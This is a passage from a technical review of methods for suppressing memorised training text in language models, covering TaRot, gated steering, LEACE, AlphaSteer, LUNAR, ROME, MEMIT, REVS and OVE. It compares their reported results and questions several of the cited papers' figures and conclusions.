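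Answer bias may not explain all the gains. The 2024 paper includes a fifth task, later dropped, in which the model names a colour from its numerical code. TaRot improved all four models tested on it, with and without solved examples, and raised Llama-3-8B's zero-shot score from 0.236 to 0.459. Because there are many possible colours, switching from one constant answer to another would help less than on Navigate, although a model can still overuse certain colour names. The gains on AG News, which has four categories, are also harder to explain by bias alone.

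### Different prompts

Singh and colleagues also checked whether TaRot depends on the wording of the prompt. They wrote three versions of the AG News instructions with the same meaning and ran a separate search for each on Qwen2-1.5B.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, unedited | 0.724 | 0.815 | 0.730 |
| Zero-shot, TaRot | 0.772 | 0.832 | 0.768 |
| Few-shot, unedited | 0.670 | 0.792 | 0.697 |
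| Few-shot, TaRot | 0.700 | 0.792 | 0.715 |

TaRot improved five of the six scores and tied on the sixth. It also narrowed the gap between the best and worst prompts, from 0.091 to 0.064 in the zero-shot test and from 0.122 to 0.092 in the few-shot test. Singh and colleagues report a larger drop of 0.145 for the unedited model, but they compare a zero-shot score for one prompt with a few-shot score for another.

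Changing the prompt raised scores more than the rotation did. Switching from the first prompt to the second raised the unedited model's zero-shot score by 0.091, while TaRot added 0.034 on average. In the main experiment, TaRot raised the same model's score on AG News from 0.691 to 0.778, but the second prompt alone raised it to 0.815. Trying a few prompts on the same labelled examples would take little compute and could replace the search for rotation angles.

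The experiment also does not show whether one set of angles works for all three prompts, because each prompt had its own search. A rotation that suppressed a spurious link between tokens should still help when the instructions are reworded, but one that corrected a bias caused by a particular wording might not.

### Film reviews and toxic text

The two generation tasks were to write positive film reviews and to continue prompts without toxic language. Reward models scored the text for positivity (higher is better) and toxicity (lower is better), and GPT-4 rated its fluency from 1 to 5.

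| Measure | Model | Unedited | Rescaling | TaRot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positivity of reviews | Qwen2-1.5B | −0.80 | 0.72 | −0.25 |
| | Mistral-7B | −0.05 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| | Llama-3-8B | −0.31 | 0.28 | 0.002 |
| Fluency of reviews | Qwen2-1.5B | not given | 1.25 | 2.24 |
| | Mistral-7B | not given | 2.12 | 2.50 |
| | Llama-3-8B | not given | 2.56 | 2.38 |
| Toxicity of continuations | Qwen2-1.5B | 4.50 | 2.29 | 4.01 |
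| | Mistral-7B | 4.31 | 3.18 | 4.01 |
| | Llama-3-8B | 4.05 | 3.18 | 3.90 |
| Fluency of continuations | Qwen2-1.5B | not given | 1.26 | 4.56 |
| | Mistral-7B | not given | 4.12 | 4.30 |
| | Llama-3-8B | not given | 4.76 | 4.24 |

Both methods improved the reward in every case, and rescaling always improved it more. On Llama-3-8B, for example, TaRot lowered toxicity from 4.05 to 3.90, while rescaling lowered it to 3.18. The TaRot models produced more fluent text than the rescaled models in four of the six comparisons. The difference in fluency was greatest in Qwen2-1.5B, where rescaling achieved its largest reward gains but left the text barely readable. On Llama-3-8B, rescaling produced the more fluent text in both tasks.

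Singh and colleagues nevertheless conclude that TaRot consistently outperforms rescaling. They base this on a combined score, which puts reward and fluency on a scale from 0 to 1 and adds or averages them. For Llama-3-8B, TaRot has the higher combined score, by 0.729 to 0.669 on reviews and 0.579 to 0.566 on toxicity. These rankings contradict the separate results. Rescaling did better on both reward and fluency, so its combined score should be higher if both methods were scaled the same way. The fluency ratings for the unedited models are missing, so readers can't check those models' combined scores or tell whether TaRot's reviews, rated between 2.24 and 2.50, are less fluent than the originals.

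One of the toxicity figures may also be a copying error. In the 2024 paper, Singh and colleagues report the same average toxicity, 3.1893, for the rescaled versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Two different models are unlikely to match to four decimal places.

### Inside the rotated models

The 2024 paper contains two analyses of what TaRot changes inside the models, both left out of the published 2025 version. In the first, Singh and colleagues applied the unembedding to the last token's residual vector after every layer, which gives a provisional probability for the correct answer. They subtracted the unedited model's probability from the edited model's. The difference was below 0.0001 throughout, and in the two larger models it appeared only near the end of the network. They conclude that TaRot mainly weakens undesired token associations and does little to strengthen the right answer.

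The measurement doesn't show that undesired associations weakened, because it covers only the correct answer. Showing that would have required reporting the probabilities of the wrong answers. If those fell while the probability of the correct answer stayed level, the lost probability must have gone to other tokens.

The result is also hard to reconcile with the F1 scores, because the search maximises the same probability that barely changed. A rise of 0.0001 on each of 20 examples would add only 0.002 to a search score that can reach 20, yet Llama-3-8B's F1 on Navigate tripled. Averaging could hide some of the change, since a shift towards "True" helps on some questions and hurts on others. Alternatively, the analysis may have tracked a different token from the one the model writes, such as "True" without the space before it. Confirming either explanation would require results for individual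 questions.

The second analysis concerns how strongly the residual vector affects the logits. Singular value decomposition breaks the unembedding into perpendicular directions and gives the strength of each. A component along a direction of strength 10 changes the logits 100 times as much as a component of the same size along a direction of strength 0.1. In the rotated models, the residual vectors aligned more with the weak directions. Singh and colleagues interpret this as how TaRot reduces the influence of some parts of the residual stream.

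Such a shift could weaken a memorised association or a useful one, and the analysis doesn't identify which tokens lost support. The highest and lowest logits didn't change significantly, so any overall loss of influence must have been small or offset elsewhere. Random rotations of the same size would be a useful control. If they also moved the vectors towards weak directions, the shift would be a side effect of disturbing the attention outputs, unrelated to the associations TaRot is meant to suppress.

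### Whether TaRot suppressed memorised associations

The experiments provide evidence that TaRot can adapt a model to a task with very few labelled examples, but they don't establish that it does so by suppressing memorised associations. Singh and colleagues infer suppression from the higher task scores, which could also come from a corrected answer bias or better formatting of the answers. They did not identify any association from the training data or measure one before and after the rotation.

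The TaRot paper describes its method as suited to models whose general ability is hidden by "noisy memorization", and accepts that it can't add new knowledge. An answer bias would hide an ability in the same way, and correcting it would add no knowledge either. The generation tasks don't help to distinguish memorisation from answer bias, because positivity and toxicity are broad tendencies, not links to particular training texts.

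A direct test would start with a known spurious link, such as the earlier example in which "visited" makes "York" more likely whatever place was visited. Using a model with public training data, researchers could confirm that the link came from particular texts, then measure the probability of "York" in new sentences before and after the rotation. If the rotation works, the probability should fall after "visited" when nothing else in the sentence suggests York, but stay high after "New". Repeating the test with random rotations would show whether the chosen angles caused the change.

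## Correcting activations only where recall is detected

Activation steering changes a model's hidden vectors while it generates text and leaves the weights alone. The simplest form, fixed steering, adds the same vector at every position:

$$h'=h+\lambda r.$$

Here $h$ is the residual vector at a chosen layer, $\lambda$ sets the steering strength, and $r$ is usually the difference between two average activations, such as the average for text the model recites and the average for other text. Suri, Anand and Bhaskar (2025) applied activation steering to memorised text in *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs Using Activation Steering*.

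A fixed steering vector shifts the activations at every token, even in text the model has never seen, but most tokens don't need correcting, even within a memorised passage. In "Alice's phone number is 555-0142", any competent model can predict "number" after "phone", and only the digits require recall.

Research on refusal shows that changing activations on every prompt can do a lot of damage. In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) applied a refusal vector to every prompt given to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model then refused all harmful requests in their tests, but the share of safe questions it answered fell from 92.4 to 4.0 per cent, and its average over four tests of usefulness fell from 67.1 to 29.1.

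*Don't Lose Focus* (2026) traces part of such damage to attention. An attention head scores each earlier token against the current one, and a vector added at the current position raises some scores more than others, so attention can drift away from the tokens a task depends on. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier findings that a vector has a strong effect on some prompts but no effect, or the opposite of the intended effect, on others.

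### Finding the tokens that need recall

GSS tries to avoid this damage by correcting only the positions where the model seems to be reciting. To find examples of such positions, Zhang and colleagues compare the model with a reference model that has had less exposure to the text. If the model gives the token at position $t$ the probability $P_t$ and the reference gives it $R_t$, the signal is the difference between the logarithms of the two, or

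$$\omega_t=\log\frac{P_t}{R_t}.$$

If both models give "number" a probability of 0.8 after "Alice's phone", the signal is zero. If the model gives the next digit of Alice's number a probability of 0.95 and the reference gives it 0.1, the signal is about 2.25. The model's confidence alone would not distinguish the two cases, since it is high in both.

Zhang and colleagues measured the signal at 1.72 million positions in twelve combinations of model and data. The top 10 per cent of positions carried between 30 and 89 per cent of the total positive signal. Correcting a few tokens could plausibly stop a recitation when that share is near 89 per cent, but the case for selective correction is weaker when it is near 30 per cent, because most of the signal then lies outside those positions.

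The signal works only if the reference has seen less of the text. As Zhang and colleagues exposed the reference to more of it, the chance that a memorised sequence scored above an unmemorised one fell from 0.92 to 0.49, which is no better than guessing. A copy of the target model with added noise was also a poor reference, at 0.58.

A suitable reference can be hard to find. For Pythia-2.8B, Zhang and colleagues used early versions of the same model as references, in some experiments the version from training step 2,000 of 143,000. The finished model is better at language generally, so a positive signal may reflect that improvement as well as memorisation. They acknowledge this and call high-signal positions candidates rather than confirmed memorised tokens. But the choice of early version made little difference to the final result. With references from steps 2,000 to 10,000, the edited model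 reproduced between 6.5 and 7.1 per cent of the test passages.

### The probe and the steer

The reference model is needed only for calibration. GSS uses the high-signal positions to calculate two directions, a probe $u$ that detects recall and a steer $v$ that the correction subtracts. Without a gate, the correction would be

$$\Delta h_t=-\beta\,(u^\top h_t)\,v,$$

so its size depends on how far the activation $h_t$ points along the probe. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the log-probability of the high-signal tokens with respect to $h_t$. For a small correction, the log-probability changes by about $g_t^\top\Delta h_t$. Adding this up over the high-signal positions gives

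$$-\beta\,u^\top M v,\qquad M=\sum_t h_t\,g_t^\top .$$

The best pair of directions therefore maximises $u^\top M v$. The matrix $M$ links the activations during recall to the changes that would make the recalled tokens less likely.

A probe chosen this way might point in a direction in which all activations are large. To prevent this, GSS requires the probe's average squared response at low-signal positions to equal 1. Suppose $M$ has the value 3 for one direction and 2 for another, with zeros elsewhere, and background activations are typically three times as large in the first direction. The unadjusted calculation picks the first direction. Dividing by background size (whitening) changes the values to 1 and 2, so the calculation picks the second.

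In general, let $C$ be the average of $h_t h_t^\top$ over the low-signal positions, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix, and factor it as $C=LL^\top$. Singular value decomposition of $L^{-1}M$ gives pairs of directions in order of strength. If the strongest pair is $\tilde u$ and $\tilde v$, the solution is $u=L^{-\top}\tilde u$ and $v=\tilde v$. During generation, GSS then applies

$$h'=\begin{cases}h-\beta\,(u^\top h)\,v & \text{if } |u^\top h|>\epsilon,\\ h & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

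The threshold $\epsilon$ is usually set so that about 10 per cent of positions in a calibration text exceed it. Calibration uses gradients but trains no weights.

Zhang and colleagues used this whitened version only for their smallest models. For Pythia and Qwen2.5-7B they subtracted the matrix for low-signal positions from the one for high-signal positions, without whitening. They also swapped the roles of the two sides, taking the probe from the gradient side of the matrix and the steer from the activation side. The correction then depends on how far the response exceeds the threshold:

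$$h'=h-\beta\,\frac{\max(u^\top h-\epsilon,\,0)}{\max(u^\top v,\,10^{-3})}\,v.$$

The two versions are not equivalent. The proof that the directions are optimal applies only to the first, so the evidence for GSS on larger models is purely experimental.

### Results on TinyMem and Pythia

The smallest models come from TinyMem, a test suite of four-layer and similarly small transformers introduced in *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2024). Some are trained on number sequences and others on Wikipedia text. The training data includes two kinds of artificial passage. In "noise" passages, some tokens are shifted by one, so 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 might become 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 11. In "backdoor" passages, a trigger is followed by one fixed token repeated to the end. Both kinds break the pattern of the other data, so a model that reproduces them must have memorised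 them.

GSS reduced reproduction from between 17.6 and 100 per cent to zero in all four combinations of data and passage type. Accuracy on number sequences stayed at about 97 per cent, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from about 58 to 63. The test conditions favour GSS because every backdoor passage ends in the same way, so one pair of directions may be enough to suppress them all, whereas real memorised passages have little in common.

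Zhang and colleagues also removed the gate and applied the same correction at every position of the Wikipedia models. Reproduction was zero with or without the gate, but perplexity was 2.4 to 4.1 points lower with it, so the gate limited the damage from the correction.

For Pythia, a passage counted as memorised if the model, given a 32-token prompt, produced the next 40 tokens correctly. GSS reduced memorisation from 89.31 to 6.96 per cent in the 6.9-billion-parameter model but raised perplexity by half. The table also includes BalancedSubnet, Sakarvadia and colleagues' own method, which trains a mask to find weights that matter for memorised passages but not for other text, then deletes them.

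| Method | Figures from | 2.8B: memorised | 2.8B: perplexity | 6.9B: memorised | 6.9B: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | Zhang and colleagues | 52.87% | 21.75 | 89.31% | 19.46 |
| GSS | Zhang and colleagues | 6.93% | 28.26 | 6.96% | 29.15 |
| BalancedSubnet | Zhang and colleagues | 5.94% | 31.52 | 86.73% | 17.15 |
| BalancedSubnet | Sakarvadia and colleagues | 9.11% | 23.02 | 6.53% | 22.73 |

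The two papers report conflicting figures for BalancedSubnet on the larger model, although both start from the same baseline of 89.31 per cent and 19.46. The method barely works in Zhang and colleagues' results, but in Sakarvadia and colleagues' results it suppresses slightly more than GSS and does much less damage. Different settings could explain the gap, but both papers also give the same running time, 233.42 seconds, so one of the rows may contain a copying error. Until someone repeats the comparison, these results don't establish that GSS has the better trade-off on Pythia.

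Exact matching also overstates the suppression. In a separate test on Pythia-2.8B, GSS cut exact reproduction from 46.1 to 8.9 per cent of passages, but inexact reproduction fell only from 42.2 to 34.1 per cent, so about 43 per cent of the outputs were still exact or close copies. Zhang and colleagues also report that GSS cut the success of several extraction prompts by roughly half or more, but they list only the prompts for which it helped.

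### Failures on fine-tuned models

The trade-off was much worse on Qwen2.5-7B, which Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on material they then tried to suppress. For three tests, they used 150 documents on healthcare, finance or machine learning, with eight copies of each document and six passes through the data. Other tests used school mathematics problems from GSM8K, with or without 100 invented personal records mixed in. Each record contained a name, email address, telephone number and account number.

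The next table gives the share of passages or records that the model reproduced and a measure of its remaining capabilities. It also includes a variant of the gate that opens only when the probe exceeds its threshold at two positions in a row. The Pythia figures differ from those above because this test used different passages and a different layer, and counted only the first 20 tokens.

| Data | Reproduced: unedited | One-position gate | Two-position gate | Utility: unedited | One-position gate | Two-position gate |
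|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, the Pile | 0.665 | 0.142 | 0.175 | 22.35 (perplexity) | 24.90 | 24.03 |
| Qwen, mathematics | 0.997 | 0.538 | 0.848 | 0.982 (accuracy) | 0.777 | 0.940 |
| Qwen, healthcare | 0.913 | 0.027 | 0.600 | 1.089 (perplexity) | 20.885 | 1.768 |
| Qwen, finance | 0.933 | 0.054 | 0.564 | 1.098 (perplexity) | 22.502 | 1.776 |
| Qwen, machine learning | 0.919 | 0.094 | 0.477 | 1.464 (perplexity) | 3.006 | 1.814 |
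| Qwen, records, 3 copies | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.610 (accuracy) | 0.220 | 0.467 |
| Qwen, records, 8 copies | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.600 (accuracy) | 0.473 | 0.570 |

On healthcare text, reproduction almost disappeared, but perplexity on a set of control documents rose from 1.089 to 20.885, which means the typical probability of the correct token fell from about 92 per cent to 5 per cent. A model rarely predicts unseen medical text with 92 per cent confidence, so it may have memorised the control documents too. If so, part of the increase would come from suppressing that memorised text, although a perplexity of 21 still suggests serious damage. The probe and steer also depended partly on the control documents, so those documents don't provide an independent test.

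The strength of the correction is part of the problem. With $\beta=1$, the second formula returns the probe's response exactly to the threshold if $u^\top v$ is at least 0.001. The healthcare result used $\beta=10$, which pushes the response below the threshold by nine times the original excess. With $\beta=1$ and a threshold that only 5 per cent of positions exceeded, reproduction fell to 0.233 and perplexity rose only to 2.019.

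GSS can fail when a model has memorised personal records more strongly. With eight copies of each record in the training data, GSS reduced the share of records the model gave out in full only from 1.00 to 0.84, and the model still produced every email address. With three copies, GSS stopped nearly all leaks, but accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 61 to 22 per cent. With one copy, the unedited model gave out no complete records, so there was almost nothing to suppress, yet the same correction cut accuracy from 60 to 34 per cent.

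These losses are unsurprising because the gate opens so often. In the mathematics test, it opened at least once in every memorised answer and every ordinary one. Even a gate that opened independently at only 10 per cent of positions would almost always open at least once in 160 tokens. The gate used in the test therefore limits how much of each answer changes, but doesn't separate memorised answers from ordinary ones.

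Better detection would solve much of this. On Pythia-2.8B, Zhang and colleagues tested an ideal gate that could open only at positions where the model was reciting. Exact reproduction was slightly higher than with the normal gate (9.7 per cent compared with 8.5 per cent), but perplexity was lower (22.38 compared with 24.69). No deployed system could use this gate, because it requires knowing in advance which tokens are recited, but the result shows that correcting only those tokens can be enough.

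### Requiring two positions in a row

The two-position gate is meant to reduce mistaken openings, since a single high response may be accidental, whereas recitation usually continues for several tokens. On Pythia-2.8B, this requirement reduced the share of ordinary passages in which the gate opened from 78.4 to 49.7 per cent, and kept 49.0 of the 52.3 percentage points of suppression. Raising the threshold instead, until the gate opened equally often, kept only 45.4 points.

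On Qwen, the two-position gate lost most of the benefit. It kept 14.8 of 45.8 points in the mathematics test and suppressed nothing with eight copies of each personal record. This may be because recall depends on isolated tokens. In a smaller Qwen model fine-tuned on mathematics, 61 per cent of the runs of positive signal were one token long. This figure is for the signal $\omega_t$, not the probe, but if the probe behaves similarly, a gate that waits for a second token will miss many of the positions that need correction. Zhang and colleagues recommend the two-position gate only where avoiding unnecessary changes is the main concern.

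### Erasing, restricting or redirecting activations

Other methods decide what to change in different ways. *LEACE* (2023) removes all the information that a linear classifier could use to detect a concept, while changing the activations as little as possible on average. It relies on a proof that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess exactly when all classes have the same average vector. If activations are centred on zero and already whitened, and $\delta$ is the difference between the averages for recited and other text, the edit is

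$$h'=h-\frac{\delta^\top h}{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}\,\delta .$$

*MidSteer* (2026) proves that this common form of steering is a special case of LEACE. In the general case, LEACE whitens the activations, removes the relevant directions and reverses the whitening. Its exact formula requires only labelled activations and no gradients.

LEACE has no gate, so it removes the same directions from the activations for ordinary text as from those for recited text. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on TinyMem, it stopped the models from reciting number sequences but reduced their accuracy from 97 per cent to between 74 and 78 per cent. The Wikipedia models still reproduced backdoor passages at a rate of 100 per cent. A model can evidently still recall a passage when a linear classifier can no longer detect the recall, perhaps because the model uses other directions or because later layers rebuild the information.

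AlphaSteer replaces the fixed vector with one that depends on the activation:

$$h'=h+\lambda\,\Delta h .$$

The matrix $\Delta$ sends activations from harmful prompts to the refusal vector $r$ and those from ordinary prompts to nearly zero. Sheng and colleagues first restrict $\Delta$ to directions that ordinary activations hardly use, called their null space, and then solve for it exactly by regularised least squares. With AlphaSteer, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 91.9 per cent of attacks, and its average usefulness score was 67.3, compared with 67.1 before. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) scales the correction separately for each token, which is closer to the approach of GSS, and reports a better trade-off on three models.

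AlphaSteer's restriction may suit memorised text less well than harmful requests. The activations for a recited news article lie in much the same directions as those for any other news article. If they lie entirely in directions that ordinary text also uses, the null-space constraint reduces the correction to zero.

*LUNAR* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) also steers a model towards refusing, but stores the change in the weights. It deals mainly with stored facts, such as the date of an invented contract. The method averages the activations for questions the model should no longer answer and, separately, for questions it already declines. It then trains the output matrix of one MLP layer to add the difference between these averages to the first group's activations, while leaving activations for the retain set unchanged. Asked about the contract, the edited model replies that it can't determine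 the date, whereas models edited by several other methods give a different, made-up one.

The TinyMem results are a poor test of AlphaSteer and LUNAR, because both methods work by triggering refusals, and models trained only on number sequences or Wikipedia text have not learnt to refuse. AlphaSteer's memorisation and accuracy scores on noisy number sequences are also identical to those of an unrelated method in the same table, so they may be a copying error. Zhang and colleagues' tests on two small modern models are more informative about LUNAR. Among settings that kept at least 90 per cent of the utility score, GSS reduced reproduction of mathematics solutions by 34 and 35 per cent on the two models, compared with 9 and 1 per cent for LUNAR. The gap was smaller on dialogue data, with reductions of 48 and 51 per cent for GSS and 30 and 43 per cent for LUNAR.

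LUNAR doesn't have to use gradient descent. Its training goal is a least-squares problem, so there is a formula for the best matrix. Let the rows of $H$ be the inputs to the MLP output matrix for both groups of questions, and the rows of $A$ the outputs it should produce. The solution is

$$\widehat W=(H^\top H+\lambda I)^{-1}H^\top A .$$

The computation needed to invert $H^\top H+\lambda I$ grows with the cube of the number of neurons in the layer, so Shen and colleagues consider gradient descent more practical.

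## Changing weights by formula

A formula can also give the change to a model's weights, as in the least-squares solution for LUNAR. The best-known formulas come from research on replacing one fact with another.

### Inserting facts with ROME and MEMIT

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes a fact by altering one matrix. To find which layers matter, they added noise to the subject of prompts such as "The Space Needle is located in the city of", then restored one internal vector at a time. In GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the vector for the subject's last token at layer 15 of 48 recovered 8.7 points, mostly through the MLP layers near the middle of the network.

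ROME treats the output matrix $W$ of one such MLP layer as a lookup table. The neurons' activations at the end of "Space Needle" form a key $k_*$, and $Wk_*$ is the value that the layer adds to the residual stream. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME replaces that value with a new one, $v_*$:

$$\widehat W=W+\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

The matrix $C$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over keys from Wikipedia text, and it limits how much the edit affects other keys. Suppose each key has two uncorrelated numbers, whose squares average 100 and 1 respectively. If $k_*=(1,1)$, the key $(1,0)$ receives 1 per cent of the change and $(0,1)$ receives 99 per cent. Without $C$, each would receive half. The formula therefore puts the new fact mostly in directions where keys from ordinary text tend to be small.

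The formula needs $v_*$ as an input, and ROME finds it by gradient descent. It adjusts a vector until the model answers "Paris" when that vector replaces the layer's output, with a penalty that discourages changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a". *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies ROME to a different kind of network, describes the same two steps. Singh and colleagues call ROME gradient-free, which is true of the weight update but not of how ROME finds $v_*$.

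ROME's successor MEMIT, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, inserts thousands of facts at once. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, ROME requires the new fact to fit exactly, while MEMIT minimises the squared error. If the columns of $K_1$ are the keys for the new facts and the columns of $R$ are the differences between the wanted and current values, the change is

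$$\Delta=RK_1^\top(C_0+K_1K_1^\top)^{-1},$$

where $C_0$ is a multiple of $C$ that sets how much weight the old associations receive. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers, and it too finds its target vectors by gradient descent.

Fitting the facts jointly, as MEMIT does, works much better than inserting them one after another with ROME. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J gave the new answer to 96.7 per cent of the edited questions with MEMIT and 21.0 per cent with ROME. Accuracy on unrelated facts was 27.0 per cent before editing, and fell to 26.6 per cent with MEMIT and 0.9 per cent with ROME.

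The same formula can suppress a fact if the target is a refusal to answer. In *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models*, Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues (2026) optimise vectors that make a model reply "Unknown" to questions about a person. Vectors found separately for each fact can conflict, so a penalty keeps them close together. Finding the vectors still requires gradient descent. Verbatim passages are also less suited to the approach, because they have no obvious replacement and an edit could interrupt them at almost any token.

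### Rewriting a neuron's output vector

Two methods avoid gradient descent by multiplying a neuron's output vector by the unembedding matrix and working with the resulting token scores. *REVS* (Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov, 2024) selects neurons that are strongly active and promote an unwanted token. For each neuron, it lowers that token's score and converts the scores back into an output vector with a pseudoinverse, repeating this until the token ranks low enough. For an email address, it targets only the two rarest tokens, since nobody can reconstruct the address without them.

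One experiment used REVS to suppress 50 memorised email addresses at a time in Llama-3-8B. For each address, the less likely of the two edited tokens had an average rank of about 60 among the model's predictions after editing, with ranks above 100 counted as 100. The model still reproduced 66 per cent of the other addresses it had memorised. With a version of MEMIT adapted for suppression, the average rank was similar, at 64, but the model reproduced only 25 per cent of the other addresses.

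*Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Hakimi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents OVE, which replaces repeated weight adjustments with a single least-squares calculation. Neuron $i$ adds its activation times its output vector, $a_iv_i$, to the residual stream. Setting $a_i$ to zero removes this whole contribution, including the neuron's support for unrelated tokens, yet other neurons may still promote the unwanted token. OVE leaves $a_i$ alone and changes $v_i$ so that the neuron can suppress that token.

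OVE picks a position in the passage, ignoring very common words and punctuation. At that position, it selects up to five MLP layers whose outputs favour the next memorised token, $t$. In each layer, it takes the five neurons whose contributions are closest to the residual vector after that layer. It keeps a neuron only if $t$ is among the 50 tokens that the neuron's output vector raises most or the 50 that it lowers most.

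The ideal edit would change the score of $t$ by some amount $\delta$ and leave every other score alone. This is usually impossible because the output vector has far fewer numbers than the vocabulary has tokens. The closest available change, measured by squared error over all tokens, is

$$\Delta v_i=\delta\,(W_UW_U^\top)^{-1}u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the column of the unembedding for $t$. The token's score then changes by $c_t\delta$, with

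$$c_t=u_t^\top(W_UW_U^\top)^{-1}u_t .$$

The fraction $c_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the token and the unembedding.

For example, suppose the vocabulary consists of the digits 5, 6 and 7, and their columns are arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The column for 5 points along $(1,0)$. Then $W_UW_U^\top$ is 1.5 times the identity matrix, so $c_t$ is 2/3 for every digit. A neuron with activation 2 and output vector $(1,1)$ adds 2 to the score of the memorised digit, 5. To reverse this contribution, OVE sets $\delta=-2$, and the formula changes the output vector to $(-0.33,1)$.

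| Digit | Contribution before | Neuron set to zero | Ideal edit | OVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.00 | 0 | −2.00 | −0.67 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.73 | 2.07 |
| 7 | −2.73 | 0 | −2.73 | −1.40 |

OVE achieves two thirds of the intended change in the score for 5 and, as a side effect, raises the scores for 6 and 7 by 1.33 each. The neuron's score for 6 is therefore still 3.46 higher than its score for 7. Setting the neuron to zero would remove this difference.

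With a real vocabulary, the edit achieves much less of the intended change. Over the whole vocabulary, the values of $c_t$ sum to the number of dimensions in the residual stream, so their average in OLMo-7B is 4,096/50,304, or about 0.08. Hakimi and colleagues compensate by aiming for a contribution 20 times as large as the original in the opposite direction. For a neuron that promotes the token, this multiplies its contribution by $1-21c_t$. The factor is −3.2 at $c_t=0.2$, so the neuron strongly suppresses the token, but 0.37 at $c_t=0.03$, so the neuron still promotes it.

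The results fit this calculation. When Hakimi and colleagues edited one position per passage, all 28 passages with a typical $c_t$ below 0.05 remained recoverable, compared with 43 per cent of the 256 passages where it was at least 0.2. Rare tokens tend to have a low $c_t$, so they are poor targets for OVE even though they seem the natural place to interrupt a passage. With at most five updates per passage, editing at the rarest token left 81 per cent of passages recoverable, while editing where the formula predicted the most suppression relative to the size of the weight change left 50 per cent recoverable.

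The full version, OVE-MA, edits several positions. After each edit, it rescores the remaining positions and moves to the best one, stopping after a set number of updates. Each change to one neuron's output vector counts as an update.

### OVE and REVS on recited passages

Hakimi and colleagues searched 10 million sentences of OLMo-7B's training data and found 634 passages that the model continued almost word for word for 20 tokens. They edited the model for one passage at a time, restoring the weights before the next edit. After each edit, they generated 21 continuations: one by greedy decoding, five by beam search (which follows several likely continuations at once) and 15 by random sampling. They counted the passage as recoverable if any of the 21 closely matched the original.

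| Method | Updates per passage | Reproduced greedily | Recoverable in 21 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OVE, one position | 2.81 | 41.01% | 63.56% |
| OVE-MA, up to 5 updates | 4.99 | 14.51% | 24.45% |
| OVE-MA, up to 20 updates | 19.41 | 1.10% | 2.05% |
| REVS | 376.01 | 12.62% | 32.02% |
| Zeroing the neurons chosen by OVE-MA | 4.99 | 49.84% | 71.92% |

OVE-MA, limited to five updates, left fewer passages recoverable than REVS, which made about 75 times as many. Measured by greedy decoding alone, REVS would have been slightly ahead. On a subset of 100 passages, increasing the number of continuations from 21 to 76 raised the recoverable share from 25 to 29 per cent for OVE-MA and from 28 to 42 per cent for REVS.

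OVE-MA's lead seems to come from its choice of positions rather than the least-squares formula. When REVS and OVE each edited only the first suitable position, REVS did far better. Hakimi and colleagues restricted REVS to that position, although Ashuach and colleagues designed it to edit two rare tokens. A fairer test would let REVS choose several positions, as OVE-MA does. The 634 passages include 240 that Hakimi and colleagues used while developing OVE, so the results may also be somewhat optimistic.

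The comparison with zeroing has a similar problem, because zeroing only cancels a neuron's support for a token, while OVE can turn it into strong opposition. OVE's advantage may therefore come from the strength of the edit rather than from preserving the neuron's other functions. Using OVE only to cancel that support would help separate these explanations.

### Side effects of OVE

OVE-MA often damages predictions of the edited token in other contexts. Hakimi and colleagues collected sentences in which the original model correctly predicted one of the edited tokens. With up to five updates, OVE-MA made 19.3 per cent of these predictions wrong, compared with 4.1 per cent for REVS. With up to 20 updates, OVE-MA made 53.3 per cent wrong. In one severe case, the edited model could no longer predict "de" after "Mishcon" in the name of the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

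This damage has little effect on general benchmark scores. Up to five OVE-MA updates changed accuracy on three general benchmarks by less than 0.4 percentage points, so the narrower test is more informative.

Edits also accumulate. In another experiment, Hakimi and colleagues suppressed 100 passages one after another, in three different orders, without restoring the weights between edits. Before any edits, the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text was 16.59.

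| Method | Rise in perplexity after 50 passages | Rise after 100 passages | Range over the three orders at 100 | Recoverable after 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVE-MA, up to 5 updates each | 1.30 | 52.88 | 1.51 to 107.65 | 3.7% |
| OVE-MA, up to 20 updates each | 3.21 | 255.17 | 8.14 to 747.42 | 0.3% |
| REVS | 0.98 | 2.10 | 1.24 to 2.60 | 26.0% |

Part of OVE-MA's suppression after 100 passages may reflect damage to the model. With up to five updates per passage, 9 per cent of passages remained recoverable in the order that did the least harm, compared with 1 per cent in the other two orders. The number of updates is a poor measure of how much an edit changes the model. After 100 passages, the total change to the weights was about four times as large for OVE-MA with five updates as for REVS.

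Hakimi and colleagues used the same settings on three other models. The next table also gives the average $c_t$, calculated from the size of each model's residual stream and vocabulary.

| Model | Average $c_t$ | Recoverable: OVE-MA, 5 updates | OVE-MA, 20 updates | REVS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 8.1% | 24.45% | 2.05% | 32.02% |
| OLMo-1B | 4.1% | 90.24% | 84.39% | 36.10% |
| SmolLM-360M | 2.0% | 72.67% | 65.33% | 14.00% |
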